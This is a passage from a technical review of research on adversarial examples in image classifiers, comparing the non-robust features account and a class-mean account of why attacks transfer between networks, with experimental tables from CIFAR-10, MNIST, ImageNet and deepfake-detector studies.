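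They explain Wallace's results in the same way. A moderately accurate network may have learned to associate green backgrounds with frogs, and so mislabel a horse on grass as a frog. A second network trained on that label learns the same association, which helps it recognise real frogs.

This reply establishes that the source network's fragile features are useful, but a theory of transfer also requires that networks trained on the original images use those features. The networks in this experiment trained on perturbed images instead. The attack runs for 100 steps to make the source network return the target label, so it may make fragile patterns much stronger than they are in any photograph. A network might learn these exaggerated patterns but ignore their weaker natural versions. Ilyas and colleagues therefore also compared how well different architectures learned from the fixed version with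 how often attacks transferred to them.

### A training set that makes ordinary training more robust

The relabelling experiments test whether fragile features are useful. Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove those features from the data, to see whether ordinary training would then produce a robust network. They started with an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and changed it by gradient descent until the network's second-to-last layer gave nearly the same outputs for it as for x. They then gave the changed image the label of x.

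The robust network's features then predict the label about as well as before. Other features come from the randomly chosen starting image and should be unrelated to the label. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built a "non-robust" dataset in the same way from a standard network. Its images look more like the random starting images than like x.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Under attack, ε = 0.25 | Under attack, ε = 0.5 |
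|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Standard training, "robust" dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard training, "non-robust" dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Under attack at ε = 0.25, networks given standard training on the "robust" dataset were about ten times as accurate as networks trained the same way on the original images. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps, did not remove the gain. Different architectures gave similar results, so the altered images had not merely encoded the original network's weights. Engstrom and colleagues conclude only that no common ingredient of training, such as gradient descent or the ResNet design, makes networks fragile on every dataset.

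A network trained on a "robust" dataset is still much less robust than one trained adversarially, partly because the altered images differ from ordinary ones. Under attack at ε = 0.25, the first network correctly classified 77% of its training images, 62% of new images altered in the same way, and 48% of ordinary test images.

The altered images may also keep some non-robust features, because the method assumes that matching the robust network's features leaves all others unchanged, and gradient descent does not guarantee this. In January 2026, Crawford and colleagues found that "robust" datasets still contain non-robust features. The "robust" dataset is therefore better evidence that changing the data can reduce fragility than that the method cleanly separates robust from non-robust features.

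### Learning methods that do not use labels

Li, Wang and colleagues, who object that non-robust features are of little use outside supervised learning (training with labels), tested this on the "robust" and "non-robust" datasets, not the relabelled ones. Their three other methods learn from images alone:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image.
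- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches.
- Diffusion models learn to restore images after someone has added noise.

After each kind of training, the researchers used labels only to fit a linear classifier to the network's features. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with the original images. For contrastive learning on CIFAR-10, this ratio was 79% with the "robust" dataset and 43% with the "non-robust" one. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of small photographs, the ratios for diffusion models were 86% and 14%, respectively. Supervised training on the same data gave 88% and 65%.

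"Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features" concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method. It compares these features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in training images to trigger a chosen label. It also reports that adversarial examples made for a network trained by one method rarely fool networks trained by another.

These results count against a strong version of the theory, in which the data alone determine which fragile features every network learns. They do not refute Ilyas and colleagues' claim about classifiers trained with labels. Their definition of a useful feature requires only a correlation with the label, and the "non-robust" dataset remained fairly useful for supervised training in this study too. The comparison with a backdoor is also limited, because a planted pattern does not help a network classify clean photographs,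 whereas training on the relabelled images does.

The way the images were made may explain part of the gap. An image in the "non-robust" dataset looks like its starting image, which was random noise in the examples Li, Wang and colleagues show. Without labels, nothing in training singles out a faint pattern from the rest of such an image. Ilyas and colleagues found that even with labels, accuracy fell from 87.7% to 45.6% when they built the "non-robust" CIFAR-10 dataset from noise instead of photographs.

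Li, Wang and colleagues also question the "robust" dataset. They found that supervised networks trained on it had little robustness to AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, under an l-infinity limit. Ilyas and colleagues had used an l2 limit.

### Why training on perturbations can work

A theory of these experiments has to explain why the source network uses non-robust features and how a second network can learn them from perturbations. Li and Li (2024) address the first question in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*. They analyse a two-layer convolutional network on artificial data that contain both robust and non-robust features, and prove that standard training learns mainly the non-robust ones and that adversarial training strengthens the robust ones.

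Simple models can also learn from seemingly mislabelled data for reasons that do not apply to images. Hayes (2020), in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, studied adversarial training with perturbations large enough to move the average input of each class across the decision boundary. Unlike in the relabelling experiment, the labels stay correct and the attack changes with the classifier at every step.

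Suppose each coordinate averages +μ in one class and −μ in the other, and the attacker can move it by ε, which is greater than μ. If the classifier's weight for a coordinate is positive, which is the correct sign, an average training step under attack lowers it in proportion to ε − μ. If the weight is negative, an average step raises it in proportion to ε + μ. Because the weight falls more slowly than it rises, over a long run it is positive for about (ε + μ)/(2ε) of the steps. This is 83% when ε is 1.5 times μ and 52.5% when ε is 20 times μ.

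With 100 coordinates, Hayes's linear classifiers reached perfect test accuracy even when ε was four times μ. But a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with l-infinity perturbations of 127/255 did no better than guessing. Hayes cites this contrast to warn against drawing conclusions about real images from simple Gaussian models.

Kumano and colleagues analyse the relabelling experiment itself, for two classes and a two-layer network with leaky ReLU units, which pass on negative inputs at a reduced size instead of setting them to zero. They assume that the training images xₙ are nearly orthogonal and that training runs forever. An earlier theorem by Frei and colleagues shows that such a network has a linear decision boundary, and the rest of the argument follows from this:

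1. The weights of the source network's boundary are a weighted sum of the training images, each multiplied by its label yₙ = ±1. Let û be the direction of this sum.
2. An attack towards the new label tₙ = ±1 adds ε·tₙ·û to the image xₙ.
3. The second network's boundary has the same form, but with the new images and labels. Each image contributes tₙ·(xₙ + ε·tₙ·û) = tₙ·xₙ + ε·û, because tₙ² = 1.

The random labels thus disappear from the perturbations' part of the sum, and every perturbation pushes the second network towards the source network's boundary. The terms from the original images still have random signs, so they mostly cancel. For a test input that is weakly related to many of the N training images, the combined effect of the perturbations is about √N times that of the original images.

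Fixed labels are harder to explain in this way. With two classes, fixed relabelling means tₙ = −yₙ, so the original images no longer cancel. If the classes are equally common and every image has the same weight, û is the class-mean direction δ̂, and the second network's average weights are

(ε − ‖δ‖)·δ̂

where ‖δ‖ is half the distance between the class means. The second network then classifies clean inputs correctly only if ε exceeds ‖δ‖. In the simplest case, with exactly orthogonal images of equal length, the theorem allows only values of ε below ‖δ‖. It therefore explains learning from random labels but not from fixed ones. In the example with two measurements, fixed relabelling worked with an ε far smaller than ‖δ‖ because the attack and the second classifier both concentrated on the fragile measurement. Kumano and colleagues also discuss flipped labels, but there they add the assumption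 that standard classifiers focus on non-robust features.

The theory also predicts that a network could learn from perturbations added to pure noise. In an artificial task with 10,000 dimensions, a network trained on 10,000 perturbed noise inputs classified the original data with 99% accuracy, without having seen any of it. With real datasets, accuracy was 27.9% on MNIST and 10.2% on CIFAR-10, and the CIFAR-10 result was no better than guessing. For CIFAR-10, the perturbations seem to be useful for training only when they are added to photographs.

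Real images are also far from orthogonal, since their pixel values are never negative and any two photographs overlap heavily. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) drops the orthogonality assumption and allows finite training and a standard one-step attack of any size. But the networks must be very wide, with a number of units that grows at least as fast as the square of the input dimension. Each unit then changes so little during training that it stays active on almost the same inputs.

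Under these conditions, a perturbation again points along a sum of training images multiplied by their labels, plus a remainder that becomes relatively small in high dimensions. Training images similar to the attacked one have more weight in the sum, because more units are active on both. A network trained on the perturbations gives the same answer as the source network on a test input z if the two networks' simplified scores for z, calculated from the original training data and the perturbations, have the same sign and are both far enough from zero.

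The theorem makes no assumption about the data, but the data determine whether these conditions hold. Kumano and colleagues give a simpler test that guarantees matching signs if z is related to the training images in a consistent way, for example by resembling most images of one class and being opposite to most of the other. Ordinary photographs will usually fail this test for ReLU networks unless someone first subtracts an average image, because all their pixel values are positive and z then resembles both classes. The networks may still agree when the test fails.

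In experiments with two Gaussian classes in 100 dimensions, about 100 units were enough for the second network to agree with the first, far fewer than the theorem requires. Kumano and colleagues point out a more basic limit of the analysis, which is that the features in their proof are sums of raw training images, while deep networks probably also respond to more abstract patterns that a two-layer model cannot represent.

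## Shared adversarial directions and the XOR counterexample: the two accounts compared

Both accounts have to explain two further results from Tramèr and colleagues. Separately trained MNIST networks shared many adversarial directions at the same image. On a slightly altered version of MNIST, however, attacks on one accurate but fragile model did not fool another.

### Counting adversarial directions

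A gradient attack finds one direction to move an image. Tramèr and colleagues asked how many independent directions would also fool the model, because two models are more likely to share adversarial directions if each has many. They looked for perturbations at right angles to each other, so that none is a combination of the others.

Let g be the gradient of the loss at an image. A small perturbation r raises the loss by about g·r. If the loss has to rise by γ before the label changes, a perturbation of length ε succeeds when g·r ≥ γ. The cosine between r and g must therefore be at least

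α = γ / (ε · ‖g‖)

Their Lemma 1 gives the largest number of perpendicular directions that meet this condition:

k = ⌊1/α²⌋

The brackets mean rounding down, and k cannot exceed the number of pixels. The squared cosines between g and any set of perpendicular directions sum to at most 1, so k·α² cannot exceed 1. An attacker reaches this limit by arranging k perpendicular directions symmetrically around the gradient, like the three edges that meet at a cube's corner around its long diagonal. Each direction then has a cosine of 1/√k with the gradient.

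The paper inverts the ratio for α, printing ε‖g‖/γ instead of γ/(ε‖g‖). Its verbal summary has the same error, with the number of directions, k, growing with γ and shrinking with ε. The correct value of k is about (ε‖g‖/γ)², so doubling ε roughly quadruples the number of directions. The error probably did not affect the experiments, which used several values of γ and counted only perturbations that changed a label.

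A follow-up paper, *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), solves the same problem for attacks that move every pixel up or down by ε. If k such patterns are perpendicular, at least one of them matches the signs of the gradient on at most a fraction ½(1 + 1/√k) of the pixels. This limit is 75% for four patterns and 55% for a hundred. For some values of k, including 4 and 100, the paper constructs patterns that all reach the limit.

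Tramèr and colleagues counted adversarial directions on MNIST, using perturbations of l2 length up to 5. Each source network had a different architecture from its target.

| Average per image | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular directions that fool the source | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Directions that also fool the target | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random mixtures of the directions that fool the source | 99% | 80% |
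| Random mixtures that fool the target | 89% | 63% |

The fully connected networks also shared many directions on the Android malware data. The attack flipped separate groups of at most 10 features and found 42 successful perturbations per application, 22 of which transferred.

For the convolutional networks, only 15% of the directions transferred, but 63% of the mixtures did. The way the directions surround the gradient can explain this difference. In a set of 15, each direction has a cosine of 0.26 with the gradient. A mixture with random positive weights typically has a cosine of about 0.87, because the parts perpendicular to the gradient largely cancel. A single direction may barely fool the source network, so a small difference in the target network is enough to make the direction fail there. The count of 2.24 therefore understates how much the two networks have in common.

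The count also depends on the attacker's limit, ε, so "25-dimensional" does not describe a fixed property of the networks. For a linear model, the number of directions, k, is the square of the ratio of ε to the distance to the boundary. If ε is 6.7 times that distance, the model has 44 perpendicular adversarial directions, even though it computes only one weighted sum of the pixels.

### How far apart the boundaries are

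Tramèr and colleagues also measured how close different models' decision boundaries are to each other. They measured how far they had to move from a test image in a straight line before the source model changed its label, then compared this with the distance for the target model. They tried three directions: towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest test image of another class, and towards a random point that the source model put in another class.

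For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the source model's boundary in all three directions. For example, in the direction of the nearest image of another class, a logistic regression's boundary was about 4 units from the image, and the other models' boundaries were on average less than 1 unit from that boundary. The main exception was attacks made on a support vector machine, which the researchers attribute to their version treating the ten classes as ten separate yes-or-no decisions.

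For two fully connected networks, the source's boundary was 1.64 away in the adversarial direction, and the target's was on average 0.32 nearer or further. A perturbation of length 1.96 would therefore typically cross both boundaries. The attack used a length of 5, so it could go far enough past the source's boundary to cross the target's too. Another search method stayed within the region where the network is exactly linear, and its perturbations transferred only 17% of the time, possibly because they lacked this margin.

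When the target network was adversarially trained, the gap grew from 0.32 to 0.63, but the total of 2.27 was still less than half the attack's length. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adversarial training hardly moves the boundary and mainly hides the gradients that attackers need.

That conclusion does not hold for later adversarial training. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with PGD, changing each pixel by at most 4/255. The attack fooled it on 32.2% of photographs, compared with 100% for a standard ResNet-50. PGD examples made on three other adversarially trained networks fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 only about 7% of the time, and those made on the standard ResNet-50 only 0.4%. Hidden gradients would not have protected it against these examples, because they were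 made on other networks.

The distances explain how an adversarial example can cross two boundaries, but not why separately trained models put their boundaries in similar places. The boundaries were also close in directions unrelated to an attack, so the similarity is not limited to the models' weaknesses.

### What the features account adds

Ilyas and colleagues propose in an appendix that the overlap arises because the shared directions correspond to non-robust features that both models use in a similar way. If they are right, the patterns that an attacker changes along these directions also help the models classify ordinary images. Without this claim about the data, the overlap might come entirely from the training method, as it does for the clustered data of Frei and colleagues, where another accurate classifier avoids the weakness.

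Directions and features cannot correspond one to one, because many perpendicular perturbations can change the same feature, as the linear model with 44 directions illustrates. The attacker also computes a new set of directions for every image, whereas a feature is a single function that applies to all images.

A direct test would be to repeat the relabelling experiment with two groups of training images, one with perturbations that fool both networks and one with perturbations that fool only the source. If the features account is right, a new network should learn to classify ordinary images mainly from the first group. Nakkiran has in effect done the second half of this test by training networks on attacks designed not to transfer, and they learned almost nothing useful.

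Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, suppressed a network's response to directions along which its class scores change in much the same way on many different images. The network became more robust but less accurate on clean images, so it had been using those directions to classify. This supports the claim that vulnerable directions are useful, but it does not test whether a second network uses the same ones.

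Another approach, described in *DVERGE* (2020), is to train a group of networks to have different non-robust features. This reduced transfer within the group to less than 6%, compared with more than 60% for earlier methods of training such groups, without a large loss of clean accuracy. The features account predicts this result, but the method trains the networks to have different vulnerabilities, so a low transfer rate is close to what it optimises. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, also try to give networks different vulnerabilities, but they do so without referring to features, by penalising networks whose gradients point in similar directions.

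Crawford and colleagues found that small perturbations often exploit bugs specific to one network, so the features account fits larger perturbations better. At ε = 3/255, 39.6% of successful adversarial examples changed other networks' outputs by less than a tenth of the normal difference between the two classes. The share fell to 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights at which small changes to the weights do little harm, lowered the share at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%. The average l2 perturbation needed to change the networks' shared features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. A training method can therefore remove many of the weaknesses specific to one network while leaving the shared features as easy to change as before.

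### A dataset on which attacks do not transfer

Tramèr and colleagues state the pessimistic hypothesis that if two models are both accurate and fragile, attacks on one will transfer to the other. If this were true, a company could protect its classifier against transferred attacks only by also making it robust to direct attacks.

Two models that each use a different half of the image, as in the earlier example, would already be an exception. The researchers wanted a more realistic case in which both models can use every pixel, so they trained a linear and a quadratic model to distinguish MNIST 3s from 7s. Both were more than 98% accurate, and gradient attacks with an l2 norm of 4 transferred between them more than 60% of the time.

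They then gave two pixels at the centre of every image positive or negative values. The two pixels have opposite signs in images of 3s and the same sign in images of 7s. This is the XOR pattern from logic, in which the answer depends on whether two inputs differ.

The product of the two centre pixels is always negative for a 3 and positive for a 7, so a quadratic model can classify every image from the product alone. A linear model can only add weighted pixels. If each sign is equally common, the value of one centre pixel gives no information about the digit, and no weighted sum of the two separates the classes. The linear model therefore has to rely on the shape of the digit.

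After this change, both models were still fragile, but neither model's attacks transferred to the other. A standard gradient attack fooled the linear model, and a change to the centre pixels fooled the quadratic one. To fool both, an attacker had to add the two perturbations. So adversarial examples common to both models existed, but an attacker with access to only one model had no reason to find them.

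The paper describes the attack on the quadratic model as flipping the sign of the two centre pixels. Flipping both leaves their product unchanged, because (−a)·(−b) = a·b, so the attacker has to flip exactly one. A single gradient step can fail in the same way. If a model uses only the product and both pixels equal a, the step moves both by the same amount s, and the product becomes (a − s)², which is never negative.

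In the class-mean account, the shift does not change the centre pixels because their averages are zero in both classes. It can change the digit's shape but not the product, so it cannot fool a quadratic model that relies on the product. The corrected condition in Theorem 2 fails for such a model because the input shift does not carry over to the feature the model relies on. Whether quadratic models are vulnerable to the class-mean shift therefore depends on the dataset as well as the type of model.

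Ilyas and colleagues would call the product a useful, non-robust feature. If each centre pixel is a or −a, the scaled product x₁x₂/a² equals +1 for every 7 and −1 for every 3, so its usefulness is 1. An attacker who can change one pixel by more than a can make the feature's correlation with the label negative, and a change of 2a reverses the feature completely. The linear model cannot represent this feature, so an attack on the feature does not affect that model.

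The dataset refutes the pessimistic hypothesis but is consistent with both accounts. Theorem 2 guarantees transfer only when its condition holds, and Ilyas and colleagues expect transfer only to models that use the same features in a similar way. The dataset does expose a weakness in their simplified picture of training, in which a classifier uses every available useful feature. The quadratic model could also have used the shape of the digit, and if it had, the attack on the linear model would probably have had some effect on it. The lack of transfer suggests that a perfect feature can largely displace weaker ones.

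### Translating one account into the other

The example with 400 weak coordinates fits both descriptions. An input's projection on the class-mean direction, δ̂·x, equals the sum of the coordinates up to a constant factor, so it has the same usefulness, 0.89. A shift of length 4 along this direction turns one class into the other and changes the usefulness to −0.89. If perturbations of that length are allowed, the projection is a useful non-robust feature, and the class-mean shift is the attack that reverses it.

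The same translation works for other data if the two classes are equally common. If an attack can change the input by at most ε in l2 norm, the projection's usefulness under attack is (‖δ‖ − ε)/s, where s is the projection's standard deviation over both classes. This usefulness is negative when ε exceeds ‖δ‖, which is half the distance between the class means.

| Class-mean account | Features account |
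|---|---|
| The class-mean direction δ̂ | The feature δ̂·x, shifted and scaled |
| Δ > 0 for a linear model | The model gives this feature a positive weight |
| ε greater than ‖δ‖ | The feature is non-robust at this limit |
| The average of −yα is greater than 1 | The input shift reverses the corresponding feature computed by the model |

On this reading, Tramèr and colleagues' result for linear models is a special case of the features account. Every accurate linear model gives some positive weight to the same feature, so an attack that reverses this feature strongly enough fools them all. The paper's additional condition for nonlinear models ensures that changes in other directions do not cancel this effect.

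The translation also shows where the two accounts focus on different features. In the example with one noisy and one precise measurement, the class-mean shift mostly changes the robust feature, while a much shorter attack reverses the fragile feature. The features account covers this shorter attack, but Theorem 2 does not.

### Where the accounts differ

Theorem 2 covers every classifier that meets its conditions, so a single exception refutes it. The images of vertical and horizontal lines refuted the published version in this way. Ilyas and colleagues claim empirically that any two models are likely to learn similar non-robust features, and one pair of models that shares none does not refute that claim. Charles and colleagues, for instance, describe two classifiers with different adversarial directions to illustrate that not all such directions transfer. Experiments are needed to determine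 how often real models resemble such a pair.

The theorem also does not cover models that fail its conditions. The convolutional network trained on 3s and 7s did not meet them, but it still mislabelled 24% of the shifted images. The features account can explain this result if we assume that the shift partly changed features the network used. However, it did not predict the 24% rate, because it has no formula for how often an attack will transfer.

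The accounts also concern different attacks. Theorem 2 is about a single perturbation computed from class averages. It does not guarantee that an attack made on one model will fool another, even when both are linear. Suppose two linear models both have a Δ of 0.55, like the one trained on 3s and 7s. Each model's weights are then about 57 degrees from the class-mean direction. If they lean to opposite sides of it, they are about 113 degrees apart, and an attack along the first model's weights increases the second model's margin on inputs it classifies correctly. A long enough class-mean shift would still fool both models. If both values of Δ were above about 0.71, the two models' weights would have to point partly the same way.

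Ilyas and colleagues set out to explain attacks found using trained models. Their account applies more widely, but its prediction depends on what the source and target models have learned, which nobody can determine directly from the data.

The most important disagreement between the two accounts is over whether models trained on the same data learn the same features. The XOR counterexample proves that different types of model can learn different features from the same data. Ilyas and colleagues think models are likely to learn the same features in practice, because the features are properties of the data distribution.

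Recent measurements on ImageNet give their claim mixed support. Wang, Zheng and colleagues mapped which pixels each network was sensitive to, and in which direction. The maps of four standard networks with different architectures had almost nothing in common, and PGD examples made on ResNet-50 fooled the other three only 2.8% of the time at ε = 4/255. The maps of adversarially trained networks resembled each other more, and attacks transferred between those networks more often relative to the success rate of direct attacks. If anything, this suggests that different networks agree more on robust features than on non-robust ones.

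The comparison again depends on the choice of attack. The best of six attacks designed to transfer raised the average from 2.8% to 14.3% at 4/255, and from 6.2% to 71.9% at 16/255. Standard networks may therefore share more than is visible in their raw gradients. But Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn that perturbations as large as 16/255 can also cause errors by damaging the image, without exploiting any shared direction.

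Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, measured the effect of shared data more directly. They trained 60 networks to recognise AI-generated or manipulated images of faces, varying the architecture, the training data and whether the networks were pretrained on ImageNet or on face recognition. They compared pairs of networks that shared one of these properties with otherwise matched pairs that did not. They used a version of AutoAttack and a second attack that looked for perturbations that still worked after small random rotations, shifts, changes of size and added noise.

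| Property that source and target share | Increase in transfer, AutoAttack (percentage points) | Increase in transfer, attack with random changes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Broad type (convolutional or transformer) | 3.73 | 7.12 |

Shared training data increased transfer under both attacks, as the features account predicts, but the increase was six times as large under the second. One possible reason is that the random changes remove perturbations that exploit one network's peculiarities and leave those that alter features of the data. This would fit Crawford and colleagues' finding that ordinary adversarial examples usually survive such changes, whereas examples built not to transfer rarely do. Mamede and colleagues did not measure features, and they trained each combination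 only once, so they could not separate these effects from chance differences between training runs.

Under the second attack, average success between networks trained on the same kind of data ranged from 21% to 37%, so most attacks still failed. Sharing data makes transfer more likely, but networks can use what they learn from it in different ways.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) examines small artificial networks that must store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. The networks in each pair differed only in their random starting point. When all the features in the data were correlated, the networks arranged them similarly and 98% of attacks transferred. When the features were correlated only in pairs, 33% transferred, and when they were uncorrelated, 5% did. In the uncorrelated case, the data did not favour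 any arrangement, so two networks could learn from the same features and still have different weaknesses.

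## Does sharing features predict which attacks transfer?

If attacks transfer because models use the same fragile features, an attack should fool a target model more often when the target shares more of those features with the source model. Testing this requires measuring shared features independently of transfer, because otherwise the prediction would be true by definition.

### Learning from perturbations

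Ilyas and colleagues measured feature sharing by how well an architecture learned from the relabelled training set. They trained five architectures on the fixed version of that set, in which the perturbations come from attacks on a ResNet-50, and tested their accuracy on ordinary images. They also trained a standard network of each architecture on the original images and recorded how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled it. Architectures that were more accurate after training on the relabelled images were also fooled more often when trained on the original ones.

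This plot provides evidence, missing from the relabelling experiment, that networks trained on ordinary photographs use the same fragile features. It compares a measurement from networks trained only on perturbed images with one from networks trained only on original images. If ordinary training ignored the patterns in the perturbations, we would have little reason to expect the two measurements to agree.

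With only five points, however, a correlation has to exceed 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so one architecture that didn't fit the trend could remove the effect. The result may also depend on how one counts a transfer. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the conference that published the paper, asked what the "transfer success rate" in the plot meant. If it includes images that a target mislabels even without a perturbation, less accurate architectures look easier to fool.

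Architectural similarity could also produce this result. A network built like a ResNet-50 may learn more easily from patterns found with a ResNet-50, and attacks made with a ResNet-50 may fool it more often. This is a rival explanation only if similar architectures share weaknesses unrelated to useful features. Otherwise, architectural similarity is just one reason networks learn the same features.

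Another possible cause is general fragility. In the fixed version, the visible object always indicates the wrong class, so test accuracy measures how much more an architecture relies on faint patterns than on visible objects. An architecture that relies heavily on faint patterns might be easy to fool with attacks from any source. At Nakkiran's suggestion, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the plot with targeted attacks, counting a success only when the target model returned the attacker's chosen label, and found the same relationship. General fragility would cause more errors, but it does not explain why they match the chosen label.

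Both plots use a single source model, so repeating them with several would be a stronger test. If shared features affect transfer, the architecture that learns best from a VGG-16's perturbations should be the easiest to fool with attacks made against a VGG-16, and the ranking of architectures should change with the source model.

### Attacks built not to transfer

Nakkiran kept the architecture fixed and changed the attack. He trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the source and ten more from new random starting weights. The non-transferring attack from his relabelling experiment takes steps that lower

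J(f, x, t) + average of J(fᵢ, x, y)

where J is the loss, f is the source network, t is the chosen wrong label, the fᵢ are the ten other networks and y is the correct label. Nakkiran gives the example of an attack that turns a dog into a plane. Planes usually appear against a blue background, so an ordinary attack may make the image bluer, which other networks would also take as evidence of a plane. The second term discourages such changes.

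He then tried the attacks on a newly trained ResNet-18. The last column of the table repeats the accuracy of networks trained on the perturbed images with fixed wrong labels.

| Attack | Success on the source | New network returns the chosen label | Clean accuracy after training on the perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-transferring, l-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Non-transferring, l2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
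| PGD, l-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| PGD, l2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |

The four attacks rank in the same order by transfer and by how much a new network learns from them. Differences in architecture cannot explain this, because every network is a ResNet-18. Perturbation size may explain part of the difference between the two PGD attacks. The l2 limit was 2.5, while a perturbation within the l-infinity limit of 8/255 has an l2 length of at most 1.74.

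Nakkiran concludes that adversarial examples can be mere bugs, and that the attack method determines whether one finds bugs or features. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the attacks without useful features are the ones that do not transfer, and report that his dataset lies close to the trend line in their plot. The two readings are compatible, since Nakkiran addresses why adversarial examples exist and Engstrom and colleagues address why some of them transfer.

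Part of the result follows from the experiment's design. The new ResNet-18 differs from the other ten only by chance, so an attack that doesn't affect any of those ten usually won't affect the new one either.

The second term also partly causes the failure to learn, because it rewards any change that makes the ten networks more certain of the correct class. A cat image relabeled "deer" may therefore end up with stronger fragile cat features than it had before, and a network trained on it would learn to associate those features with deer. So the low accuracy does not show what a network would learn from perturbations that contain no useful features. Random labels would make a cleaner test, because neither the visible cat nor its fragile features would then predict the label.

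The attack succeeds on the source network about 99% of the time, which shows that the network has weaknesses of its own as well as ones it shares with every ResNet-18. The attack's construction did not guarantee this success. If all of the network's weaknesses had been features that every ResNet-18 uses, the two terms would have worked against each other and the attack would usually have failed.

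### One perturbation, two wrong labels

The features account also predicts which wrong label a target model will return. If an attack adds dog features to a picture of a cat, two models that use those features in the same way should both return "dog". Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, therefore divided transfers into "same mistakes" and "different mistakes". They counted only images that both networks originally classified correctly and on which the attack fooled the source.

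In most transfers, both networks made the same mistake. Across pairs of networks, the rate of same mistakes had a correlation above 0.99 with the overall transfer rate, but this is unsurprising when same mistakes make up most transfers. A further test used images of 100 closely related types of aircraft. In targeted attacks on a ResNet-18, between 6.0% and 9.8% of the errors on a VGG-16 matched the ResNet-18's wrong label, compared with about 1% expected from random wrong labels.

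Networks still made different mistakes as they became more alike. On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the rate of different mistakes under one-step targeted attacks was around 20% even between networks with the same architecture and starting weights. Larger perturbations led the networks to make the same mistake more often, but did not reduce the number of different mistakes.

Waseda and colleagues propose that one perturbation can contain features of two classes, such as dog and frog. One network then labels the image "dog" and another labels it "frog", depending on which features each relies on more. To test whether this is possible, they built an attack that pushes one network towards a randomly chosen label and a second network towards a different one. The attack succeeded against each network on more than 90% of CIFAR-10 and STL-10 images. They then trained new networks on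 the perturbed images, using either the first network's labels or the second's. Guessing would give 10% accuracy.

| Dataset and attacked networks | New network | Accuracy, first network's labels | Accuracy, second network's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | 51.3% | 10.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | VGG-16 | 53.9% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-10, two ResNet-18s | ResNet-18 | 50.1% | 59.2% |
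| STL-10, ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | 24.0% | 53.7% |
| STL-10, ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | VGG-16 | 25.4% | 56.0% |

In most cases, new networks learned useful features of both classes from the same images. Waseda and colleagues describe every result as better than guessing, but 10.2% is not meaningfully better. That result might reflect features that only certain architectures can learn, which Engstrom and colleagues allow for. However, a ResNet-18 learned well from the VGG-16's labels on STL-10, so the 10.2% may instead come from a failed training run.

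The experiment shows that a perturbation can contain features of two classes, but this may not be why models ordinarily make different mistakes on the same adversarial example. An attack aimed at "truck" may add no dog features but remove enough cat features that a target network returns "dog", the class it most easily confuses with cats. Waseda and colleagues also don't rule out other mechanisms.

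They expected attacks that have to work on several networks to cause fewer different mistakes, since such attacks should rely on features that many networks use. They attacked a ResNet-18 alone or together with a DenseNet-121, and tested 5,000 images on a VGG-16. Adding the second network raised the number of same mistakes from 426 to 842 and lowered the number of different mistakes from 250 to 216. But the joint attack fooled the ResNet-18 on fewer images, 3,012 instead of 4,586. As a share of the images that fooled the ResNet-18, same mistakes rose from 9.3% to 28.0% and different mistakes rose slightly, from 5.5% to 7.2%. The joint attack therefore seems to add shared features without removing the cause of different mistakes.

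### Slightly robust source models

*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) showed that a small amount of adversarial training makes a network a better source of transferable attacks. The features account seems to imply the opposite. An adversarially trained network relies less on fragile features, so attacks on it should change fewer of the features that standard networks use.

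The experiments used targeted attacks on ResNet-50s trained with l2 perturbations of different sizes. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 16/255, and they counted as successful only if the target network returned the chosen label.

They also tested whether networks share features. They altered one image until the source's second-to-last layer gave nearly the same outputs for it as for an unrelated image, then measured the cosine between the target network's outputs for the two images. A higher cosine means more similar outputs. The table gives results for a standard source and for sources trained with l2 limits of 0.1 and 1. ViT is a vision transformer, and CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions.

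| Target | Attack success: standard | Limit 0.1 | Limit 1 | Feature similarity: standard | Limit 0.1 | Limit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.486 |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% | 0.672 | 0.726 | 0.679 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 39.6% | 68.9% | 53.6% | 0.085 | 0.237 | 0.202 |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.203 |
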